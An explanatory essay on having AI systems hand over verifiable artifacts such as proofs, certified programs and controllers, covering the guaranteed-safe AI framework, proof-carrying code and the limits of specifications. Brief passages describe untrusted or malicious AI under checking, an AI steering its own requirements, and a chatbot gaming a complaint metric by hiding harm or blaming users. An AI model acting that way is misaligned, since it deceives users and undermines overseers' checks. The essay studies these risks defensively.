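# Delivering verifiable artifacts instead of direct actions: a design pattern for general AI

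## What it means to deliver a checkable artifact instead of acting

A checkable artifact is a finished product, such as a program with its proof, that someone can accept or reject without trusting whoever made it. Several AI safety research programs propose that capable AI systems deliver such artifacts instead of acting on the world directly. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s as a way to run code from untrusted sources. It has drawn new interest because people know how to verify that some products are correct, but not yet how to verify that a powerful AI system is trustworthy.

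Suppose the air in a frozen-food warehouse has to stay between −25 °C and −18 °C, and a valve keeps it in that range by letting refrigerant into the cooling coils. An AI system could take on this job in three ways.

The AI could act directly, reading the thermometer and working the valve itself, day and night. The owner would then have to trust every command it issues, including commands in conditions nobody tested, and a bad command would take effect before anyone could look at it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

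The AI could advise an operator when to turn the refrigerant valve. The operator's review protects the owner as long as the operator can tell good advice from bad, as a refrigeration engineer can for a cold store. But if the AI knows far more than the operator, or sends recommendations faster than anyone can think them over, approval becomes a formality and the owner is back to trusting the AI.

Or it could deliver a controller and a proof that the controller keeps the temperature in range. A controller is a rule or program that turns measurements of a physical system into commands to it. Someone checks the proof and installs the controller, and the AI has no further part in running the store. Recasting a task means restating it in this way, so that the AI delivers a checkable artifact.

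The program might be very short. Once a minute it reads the thermometer, then opens the valve at −20 °C or warmer, closes it at −23 °C or colder, and otherwise leaves it alone. The proof needs some facts about the building. If the air never cools with the valve closed, never warms with it open, and never changes by more than half a degree a minute, then air that starts between −23.5 °C and −19.5 °C stays in that range. When a reading is −20 °C or warmer, the valve opens and the air can only cool, to no lower than −20.5 °C by the next reading. When a reading is −23 °C or colder, the valve closes and the air can only warm, to no higher than −22.5 °C. When a reading is in between, the air can change by at most half a degree in either direction, so it stays in the range. The air is therefore still in the range at the next reading, and the same reasoning applies to every reading after that.

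The pieces of this example have standard names. The requirement that the air stay between −25 °C and −18 °C is the specification, a precise statement of the requirements an artifact must meet. The half-degree limits belong to the world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings used to check the specification. The narrower band from −23.5 °C to −19.5 °C is a certificate, extra data delivered with an artifact to make it much easier to check than to produce. The checker is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects the artifact. A reader with a pencil can do the checking here, but anything larger requires software. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the checker's acceptance to be reliable, including the checker itself, the specification, the world model and the hardware.

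That list does not include the AI, because even a malicious AI could get a program past a sound checker only if the program kept the modeled store cold. In exchange, the owner depends heavily on what is on the list. If a driver props the loading door open and the air warms by three degrees a minute, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. An operator in the warehouse would have noticed the door. A specification about the air may also be the wrong one if the owner cares about the temperature of the fish.

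### Finding and checking

Delivering an artifact for someone to check is useful only where checking it is easier than making it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8,051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, then tried dividing by one candidate after another, and missed the problem. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order reaches the first factor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. The trick was to see that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, regardless of how the factors were found.

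The gap is much wider for larger numbers. In 1984 a Cray computer took 32 hours to finish factoring 2²⁵¹ − 1, which earlier estimates had said would take conventional machines about 10²⁰ years. A computer can multiply the five factors back together in well under a second. Pomerance also notes that the expected speed of the factoring methods he describes rests on unproved assumptions, but someone who only wants the factors can ignore this, because multiplying them shows whether they are correct.

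Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that the product is 8,051, but it does not show that 83 and 97 are prime, so a customer who wanted prime factors would need a further check. Each kind of claim needs its own kind of certificate, and finding a suitable one can take ingenuity. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that supply a certificate with each answer. One of its examples, put in terms of a dinner party, is whether a host can seat the guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarreled sit together. A conventional program answers only yes or no, so the host cannot tell whether a bug produced the answer. A certifying program supports a yes with a seating plan. It supports a no with a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarreled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but because their number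 is odd, the last would sit at the same table as the first, with whom they have quarreled. The ring is enough to prove the answer, even if the host does not know the theorem that such a ring exists whenever the answer is no.

A certifying program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a certificate *w*. A checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*. McConnell and colleagues add that the checker should be simple and that the user should also be able to understand why *w* proves this. If the checker rejects, the user discards the output, even though the fault may lie only in the certificate. The survey counts more than a hundred such algorithms, and none of them requires the user to trust that the program is free of bugs.

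Mathematical proofs fit the same pattern. A fully written-out proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of *k* symbols yields *kⁿ* strings of length *n*. The number of candidates therefore grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while a checker only has to read one string. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

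Most people who write such proofs use a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) in which users write statements and proofs in a form that a machine can check. A modern proof assistant is a large program, with libraries of earlier results and search routines that fill in tedious steps, but only a small core, the kernel, has to be correct. The search routines assemble a complete proof, and the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel is sound, it rejects any invalid proof, whether the error came from a bug in a search routine or from an AI trying to cheat. An accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether it is the statement they wanted to prove.

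That question becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will then have to audit carefully. This is somewhat better than having to trust the producer, because a specification is far shorter than the search that satisfied it, and outsiders can read it and object. But a mistake in the specification passes into every artifact checked against it.

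### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues gathered several proposals of this sort under the name guaranteed-safe AI. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier (the checker, in the terms above), which supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

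The verifier needs a world model because most of what people care about lies outside the computer. Without one, it can only establish how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, such as that the valve opens whenever the reading is −20 °C or above. To establish anything about the air or the food, it also needs a description of what opening the valve does. This description need not be exact. The cold-store model only assumes limits on how fast the temperature can change, and the proof covers every course of events within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people, whose behavior nobody can predict in detail. The model should allow a set of possible behaviors, and the specification should have to hold for all of them.

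Instead of a complete proof, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably converges on such a limit as the computer does more work. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and understand). It puts ordinary testing near the bottom and counts only the top three levels as strong guarantees. For formal proofs, the second-highest level is enough in the authors' view, because people need to understand only the simple checker.

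Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is their reply to the standard objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a program proven safe for *n* steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the cold-store model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, the guarantee falls to about 59 percent. The store may do much better than that, since a wrong model does not always mean spoiled food, but the proof does not support a stronger claim. Long guarantees therefore need extremely reliable models or a way to detect in time that the model has failed.

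The guarantee may apply to the AI itself or to its output. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot, the AI goes on acting, so the guarantee has to cover whatever it does next. In another, a language model translates old programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain classes of security flaw, and the world model defines which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. Once the verifier has accepted the translation, nobody needs to know how the language model works or what its goals were. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of safety research, describes one aim of the field as getting "not-fully-trusted AIs to produce highly trusted outputs". The entry adds that the approach does not depend on extracting an AI's hidden knowledge, though it does depend on settling the concepts used to describe the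 world.

The framework is a research agenda. Most of its examples, some as ambitious as stabilizing the climate, are things to attempt, and it acknowledges that accurate world models, precise specifications and large-scale verification are hard to achieve.

### Early history

The first worked-out version of this pattern came from operating systems research rather than AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system could safely run a program from an unknown source inside its kernel, the core of the system. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* extended the method to programming languages. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and a mechanical procedure turns any program into a logical formula that, if provable, guarantees the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.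 The receiver recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it, so a producer cannot attach a sound proof about a harmless program to a harmful one. If someone tampers with the package and it still passes, the altered code is also safe. The receiver has to trust only the policy and a simple proof checker.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic for an application. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language, which has no built-in protections. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters that used any of three existing safety methods. The guarantee was narrow. The policy governed which parts of memory a filter could read and write, so a filter that selected the wrong packets could have passed. The processor model left out the cache, timing and interrupts.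 Although the proofs for these filters were generated automatically, Necula and Lee called automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

Writers on AI safety approached the subject differently, by asking how to get useful work from a system too dangerous to act freely. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed one answer, an "oracle" AI that can only answer questions. This restriction limits how the AI can affect the world, but its answers are still advice that someone has to judge. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own aims. Whether such tools can compete with agents is still disputed. In 2023, Drexler proposed separating three tasks: specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.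 Dalrymple and colleagues credit him with conceiving of safe AI systems in this form before they did.

Tegmark and Omohundro joined the two lines of thought in 2023. They proposed that AI remove the obstacle that had held back proof-carrying code by discovering the algorithms, writing the programs and finding the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI would never write the proof checker. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) explains this division of labor with a rocket. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a new way of flying to the space station, people would ask him to write it as a program and then verify the program, rather than put him at the controls. Tegmark calls the general method vericoding, which means generating code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification.

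The 2023 paper goes further and calls provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. It argues that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a capable enough adversary may find out how. This argument is sound for a mathematical model of the machine. However, a system may be safe even if nobody has found a proof yet, and a proof about the model protects the physical machine only to the extent that the model matches it.

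ARIA has changed course and now aims to build open-source tools that, according to Ammann in May 2026, would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts faster and at a larger scale than ever before.

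## Deciding whether a task can be recast, and by what kind of check

AI agents can produce verified artifacts only for tasks that come down to something a checker can read. The cold store was an easy case, because its owner could state the requirement as a temperature range and follow the proof with a pencil. Five questions help to tell how far another task resembles it:

1. Can the customer state what matters as a property of the product itself, or of a model the customer trusts?
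2. Is there a check that costs less than making the product and deserves more trust than the producer?
3. Can the AI finish its part and hand over, or does the work need continuous reaction?
4. Does the product stay valid between the check and its use?
5. Who carries it out afterwards?

An unfavorable answer often shows which part of the task to leave to a person or what else the AI would have to deliver, and it rarely rules out the whole task.

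### Working through the questions

A request can be hard to check because the check takes too much computation or because nobody has defined a right answer. Counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula is a precise problem, and a short program can solve it by trying every combination, but the program may take too long to be practical. A reader's comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an online essay about how hard it is to judge other people's work, contrasts this with choosing the best refrigerator according to one's own long-term values. No amount of computation can settle that choice. The buyer can still state some requirements, such as a width of at most 60 cm and a price under $900, and check the AI's suggestion against them. The remaining requirements are hard to write down.

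A requirement is sometimes easier to state for a whole system than for one of its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can use positions and speeds to specify that a car must not hit one. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing specifications for whole systems.

Whether an easy check exists depends on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but testing it takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher with an answer key marks a hard problem at a glance. A customer can also refuse products that are hard to judge. For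 example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but someone who needs a program that stops can accept only those that come with a proof that they do.

An easy check is of little use if it accepts bad work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared automated judges of whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Of the failed attempts, two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, passed at least 45 percent and at least 22 percent respectively. In the theoretical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who are good at checking improve their output by delegating to AI, while others rationally delegate but produce worse work than before.

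A hand-over point allows the check to come before any irreversible step. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list reversibility among eleven traits that affect how to delegate a task. Their examples include drafting an email, which is easy to reverse, and sending one, which is not. If the work needs constant reaction, the AI can deliver a controller, as in the cold store, provided someone can model what the controller has to react to. Another option is to divide the work into periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes again. A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover less time.

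Some answers, such as the factors of 8,051, never change, but a delivery plan can be out of date within hours of being checked. A product may even change the conditions under which it passed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, in which case an earlier safety record no longer applies. A related problem, raised by Ammann, is that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Repeating the check at the moment of use deals with both problems if the check is fast and its data are current.

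A guarantee about a plan covers only the behavior that the guarantee's world model allows. A valve does what its controller commands, but a nurse or a driver may misread the plan, improvise or refuse. If the AI itself carries out the plan, the owner must again trust every action, unless a simple program compares each action with the approved plan and blocks any that don't match.

### Kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

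Suppose an AI delivers a program that sorts lists of numbers. A proof that the program is correct would cover every possible list, but the program can instead return a certificate with each sorted list that covers only that list. The certificate records where every number went, and a checker uses it to confirm that the numbers are in order and none is missing. The checker rejects any wrong answer, even if the program has bugs.

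An exhaustive search runs the program on every possible input, which is practical only if there are few enough inputs. A bounded search covers every input up to some limit. For example, a computer can try all 1,111,111 lists of at most six digits, counting the empty list, in seconds, but this search would miss an error that occurs only on longer lists.

A statistical bound comes from a random sample. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of lists, it passes *n* random trials with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3/*p*. So 3,000 random lists without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the program fails on fewer than one list in a thousand. The number of trials soon becomes impractical as the permitted failure rate falls. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails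 less than once in a million miles. By the same arithmetic, the confidence is only about 63 percent, and 95 percent would take three million miles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual requirement for computer-controlled safety-critical systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take three billion trials without a failure, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing has to be backed by a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

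Random samples also give little protection against a producer who cheats, because a program that fails only on one secret list would almost certainly pass.

An experiment answers questions about the physical world, such as how much battery power a phone uses while sorting. It can expose errors in the world model as well as in the product, but only under the conditions tested.

Ordinary testing uses chosen inputs, so it finds errors without showing how many remain, and a product that passes may still not be what the customer needed. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave early-2025 AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of thin test coverage, formatting errors or poor overall quality. Tests can also be too strict. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which AI writes the checks for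 agents' tasks, includes an instruction to check only results the task description requires, because a check on internal details would reject correct work done in another way.

Human review is the last choice of check, because nobody knows how much a reviewer misses. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks for AI, human graders agreed with one another 84.6 percent of the time. People also overlook flaws they do not know to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues, for example, that most household goods have defects that make life worse but that buyers never notice. Still, a reviewer may realize that the specification was wrong, which a proof checker cannot do.

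Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of eleven verifier levels covers much of the same ground:

- Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and most human review belongs there.
- Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised tests to automated searches for failures that also examine the system's internal states.
- Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if the testing ran forever.
- Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any given time.
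- Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a formal proof.
- Level 10 is a guarantee of the same kind, with a proof short enough for people to read.

Proofs and exhaustive searches therefore reach level 9 or 10. Certificates do too, but only for the answers they accompany. Bounded searches and statistical bounds come closest to level 8. Experiments don't clearly fit on the scale, because it grades how well someone has checked a system against a world model, and an experiment can show that the model itself is wrong.

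The paper's definitions suggest why it counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Every real check stops at some point, and a method that would eventually reach every input gives no figure for what it has missed after a day or a year, so the owner cannot derive a limit on risk from it. From level 8 upward, the owner has a figure when the check stops.

### Seven tasks

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest code translation, driving, household robots, medical diagnosis and compute-center management as problems their framework might solve. Applying the five questions to these problems leads to very different results.

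Translating a program from C into Rust suits the pattern best. The AI finishes its work before anyone runs the new program, a computer executes the program, and a proof that the translation is correct remains valid as long as the program and the environment it runs in stay the same. Formally stating that the two programs do the same thing is hard because they may be organized very differently. A faithful translation may also reproduce mistakes in the original.

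A car has to react many times a second, so the AI would have to deliver a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked set of rules for the driving scenarios that engineers have modeled, and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. A monitor checks for signs that the car has left the modeled scenarios. If it finds any, a backup system brings the car to a safe state, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. But the controller gets the positions of other vehicles from neural networks, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safety mechanism for such a car can hardly avoid relying on AI for the same information. A proof could therefore show that the car avoids the objects it detects, but not that it detects every object.

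The household robot has the same difficulty in homes that nobody has modeled. It also keeps learning after delivery, so by June it differs slightly from the robot that passed a check in March. A small fixed part of the robot, such as a controller that limits its speed and force near people, is easier to recast.

Medical diagnosis is hard to recast because the specification calls for a precise diagnosis, and nobody has a trusted mathematical model of the whole human body. A program can still compare a proposed prescription with the patient's recorded allergies and published dose limits, and a laboratory test can help confirm a suspected infection, but the diagnosis itself remains advice to a doctor.

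Much of managing a compute center can be divided into hourly decisions, although it looks like continuous control. The AI proposes how to share out the machines for the next hour, and a short program checks whether the proposal respects every contract and legal cap. If it does not, the center uses a fixed default. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to detect attempted break-ins, which is much harder to recast because attackers look for whatever the model left out.

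A driver with 20 parcels can visit the addresses in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A program can check whether a given order gets the van to every address within the promised hours by adding up driving times from a table. If a road closes at noon, the dispatcher can run the check again with new times. Proving that no shorter route exists is much harder and would need a separate certificate.

Suppose two siblings quarrel over their late mother's belongings and want to be on speaking terms again. Checking a document can't show whether they have reconciled, and a mediator has to respond to each thing they say. The AI can still propose a way to divide the belongings. Each sibling spreads 100 points over the items, and the AI looks for a division that gives each of them at least 50 points by their own count. Either sibling can check the addition, but a fair division may not end the quarrel.

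| Task | Artifact | Check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | Rust program with a proof that it matches the C original | Proof | Mistakes carried over from the original; attacks outside the security model |
| Driving | Controller, monitor and backup for modeled scenarios | Proof or probability bound, plus road tests | Perception; events that neither the model nor the backup covers |
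| Household robot | Controller that limits speed and force near people | Proof for the limits; tests for the rest | Quality of the chores; other harms, such as a spilled hot drink |
| Medical diagnosis | Treatment plan with supporting evidence | Comparison with allergies and dose limits; laboratory tests; a doctor's review | Causes nobody considered; gaps in the patient's record |
| Compute-center management | Allocation of machines for the next hour | Complete check against contracts and legal caps | What customers run on the machines; break-ins |
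| Delivery round | Ordered list of stops with arrival times | Addition from a table of driving times; a certificate if the round must be the shortest | Accuracy of the table; what the driver does |
| Mediating a quarrel | Proposed division of the belongings | Addition; consent of both siblings | Honesty of the points; the relationship |

### Ease of checking and what AI can learn

A check that takes little effort also helps developers train the producer. In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to attempts that passed a check. Wei therefore proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His conditions are that people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes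 seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on by guessing and checking. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces.

If Wei is right, AI will be most capable at the tasks that suit recasting. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, which leaves few cases for comparison.

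Other research supports parts of the claim. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Developers had also focused on improving AI in these fields, which may explain the speedup as much as the ease of checking does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a language model check answers helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than with tasks such as recalling facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This confirms that some tasks are easier to check than to solve, but it does not show that AI masters those tasks sooner.

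Some evidence complicates Wei's claim. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of evaluations by workers and found success rates rising quickly, and at a similar pace, for short and long job tasks, which suggests broad progress even where people have to judge the results. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models released over three years. The early attempts were too poor for an automatic check to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify even though the models were improving steadily. How verifiable a task seems can therefore depend on how good the model attempting it already is. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* warns against treating all such tasks alike, and one commenter there expects AI to automate the ones that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. None of this research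 tests Wei's claim directly, which would require comparing tasks that differ only in how easy they are to check.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had an AI model rate 17,951 tasks from a database of US occupations. Of the tasks it scored, the model classed 43.9 percent as physical work. The rest averaged 6.6 out of 10 for producing something concrete that others can judge separately from how it was made, but only 5.2 for how reliably anyone can verify the result. A strategy report, for example, is a concrete product, but experts may never agree on whether its advice was right.

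These ratings do not measure how many tasks would pass the five questions. They allow for AI judges and for methods that may arrive within five years, so a high verification score does not imply that a task's output can be checked with anything close to a proof. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their ratings with how people use AI. The ratings also describe jobs, not requests to AI assistants, so they do not show how often a conversation with an assistant ends in a product.

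*The Delegation Divide* (2026), which also used AI models as raters, classed only 2.4 percent of 18,796 job tasks as fully delegable to AI agents and another 47.6 percent as delegable in substantial part. Clerical workers had by far the largest share of fully delegable tasks. The study attributes this to their work being digital, having a stated goal and going to someone else for acceptance.

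## Requirements that resist being written down

Clerical work usually comes with a stated goal, but many customers cannot state theirs, for one of three reasons that call for different remedies. They may know what they want without being able to say it. What they say may not cover cases that nobody has thought of yet. Or what they want may change, sometimes because of the product they asked for.

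### Knowing more than one can say

Michael Polanyi (1962) writes in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and some have a completely wrong idea of how they do it. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole that they form, and cannot attend fully to both. A cyclist who concentrated on every muscle movement would be unable to ride. Recognizing a face works similarly. British police at the time had witnesses pick the closest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the resulting picture served only as one clue among others.

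Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the actions that make up a skill, and so make some tacit knowledge explicit. But he considers such studies always incomplete, because someone who has learned the separate actions still has to find the knack of combining them.

Tacit knowledge makes a task hard to recast when it concerns what counts as a good result. A woman who wants a portrait of her late grandfather can reject poor likenesses, but she can't write down what makes a good one. Tacit knowledge of how to achieve a result need not be an obstacle. An engineer who wants a controller for a self-balancing bicycle can require that it keep the bicycle upright at certain speeds, without explaining how a cyclist does it.

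Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, found the same difficulty in software. One of his cases involves a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and the original group gave them its code, documentation and written design discussions. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years, the old structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it ineffective.

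Naur concludes that programmers hold a "theory" of their program. They can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is there, and work out how to meet a new demand. Meeting a new demand depends on seeing how it resembles what the program already does. Naur argues that no set of rules can express this resemblance, just as none can express the resemblance between faces. He notes that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways. A checker that tested only whether the compiler translated programs correctly could therefore accept the patches that the original group rejected.

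Naur's cases come from his own experience or from people who described theirs to him. They show that extensive documentation was not enough in those cases, but they don't prove that no documentation could be. Machines have also learned to recognize faces without anyone writing down the rules. But the online essay *Michael Polanyi* (2026) describes a difficulty that the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati raised in 2021, which is that neural networks learn tacit knowledge from data but cannot put it into words either. A customer could still use a network as part of a specification, for example to judge likeness in portraits. The network then becomes part of the trusted base, although nobody can read it to check for mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications of this kind at level 4 on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every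 context).

A customer can also make some of the knowledge explicit. The compiler's original programmers could work out what was wrong with each patch they disliked and turn some of their objections into rules that a program can check. One rule might be that every new kind of statement has to use the existing table of operations. Someone who knows the compiler would still have to review patches for the problems that can't be turned into rules.

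### Words that leave cases open

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what would show beyond doubt that there is a cat next door. Someone could look at it, stroke it and make it purr. But if the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the ordinary use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Waismann said that ordinary terms have an "open texture", meaning that their application to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how to apply such a term in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee all of them.

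Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but a basketball club can replace it with "at least 190 cm". Ogleznev's *The "Open Texture" of Empirical Concepts and Linguistic Anti-Reductionism of Friedrich Waismann* describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and holds that people can remove vagueness but not open texture. A club with a precise height rule may still have to decide how to apply it to a player with artificial legs.

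*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters to anyone writing a specification. Further investigation may settle a case whose answer isn't yet known, but if the meaning of the word leaves the case open, somebody has to decide it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought its makers had never weighed the peace of the park against children's enjoyment of such toys, so whoever deals with the first toy car has to choose between them.

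The problem remains even with a formal definition, because the definition also gives an answer in cases that nobody considered. A program at the park gate could define a vehicle as anything that has a motor and weighs more than 50 kg. That definition covers every object the gate can weigh and inspect, but the program would stop an ambulance and let in a horse-drawn carriage.

A safer design has rules for the cases people can foresee and refers the rest to a person. The gate could admit anything on one list, refuse anything on another, and call a park keeper about everything else. If nobody had thought to list ambulances, the keeper would decide whether to let one in. A proof could show that the gate admits nothing outside the first list without the keeper's approval, but not that the keeper decides well. The lists can also contain mistakes, because a case that looks familiar may differ from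 earlier ones in a way nobody expected to matter.

### Requirements that change

In 1977, about 70 percent of US spending on programs went to maintenance and only about 30 percent to development, according to Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*. Lehman counted every change after a program's first version as maintenance, including improvements and adaptations as well as repairs. He argued that the need for continual change comes from the way people use computers. An online review with the same title, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), explains his three types of program:

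- An S-program is completely defined by its specification. A program that factors numbers is an example.
- A P-program solves a real-world problem that its specification only approximates. A route planner may correctly add up the times in its table and still send the van into traffic, in which case someone has to change the program.
- An E-program mechanizes a human activity and becomes part of the world it models. If every delivery firm in a town used the same planner, it could send all their vans down one quiet street and cause the delay it was meant to avoid.

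An E-program can therefore be useless even if it satisfies its specification, or work well enough while violating it. Lehman nevertheless held that engineers can always divide a P- or E-program into modules small enough to be S-programs. If he is right, every module of the route planner could become a checkable artifact, such as one that adds up driving times or one that confirms no address is missing. But verified modules do not guarantee that the whole planner is useful, and Lehman regarded such modules as complete and correct only for the moment. One reader of the review objects that Lehman had very little data, but this mainly affects his statistical laws of how programs grow, and the distinction between the three types does not depend on those laws.

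Requirements can also change before anyone uses the product. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) disputed the advice to finish a specification before starting to build, because the available technology may force changes and building can suggest improvements. For example, a stack (a store that returns the most recently added item first) has no size limit in theory, but programmers who build it as an array may have to accept one. Programmers who add a search command to a text editor by reusing an existing routine may find that the routine also accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. The customer may want that feature once someone mentions it.

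When requirements are hard to write down, customers can treat the specification as a draft. The AI delivers a first version and reports which requirements it could not meet and which extra features would be easy to add. The customer then revises the specification before the next round. Each revision may break existing proofs, which then need repair.

This arrangement gives the producer some influence over the standard it has to meet. Suppose an AI cannot prove that a queue of emergency calls never overflows, and proposes a limit of 1,000 waiting calls. The limit may be sensible, or it may mean that the system drops calls during an earthquake. A customer who approves the change as a technical detail gives up a requirement without noticing. Faster AI can produce each round sooner, but people still need just as long to understand what they are approving.

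### A chatbot that must never give harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking blood-pressure tablets that make her dizzy. Whether a "yes" would harm her depends on her other illnesses, the other medicines she takes and whether she will see her doctor next week. A checker would need a world model containing these facts and a prediction of how she would respond.

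Even a perfect prediction of the outcome would not always settle whether advice is harmful, because "harmful" is a vague term. Suppose the woman stops taking the tablets, feels better for ten years and dies a year earlier than she otherwise would have. Some people would say the advice harmed her and others would call it a reasonable trade, even if they agreed on all the facts.

A developer might use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm, such as a complaint within 30 days. This might work reasonably well for ordinary replies. But a chatbot trained to avoid complaints could learn to give advice whose harm appears after two months, or to convince users that any trouble was their own fault. This illustrates Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

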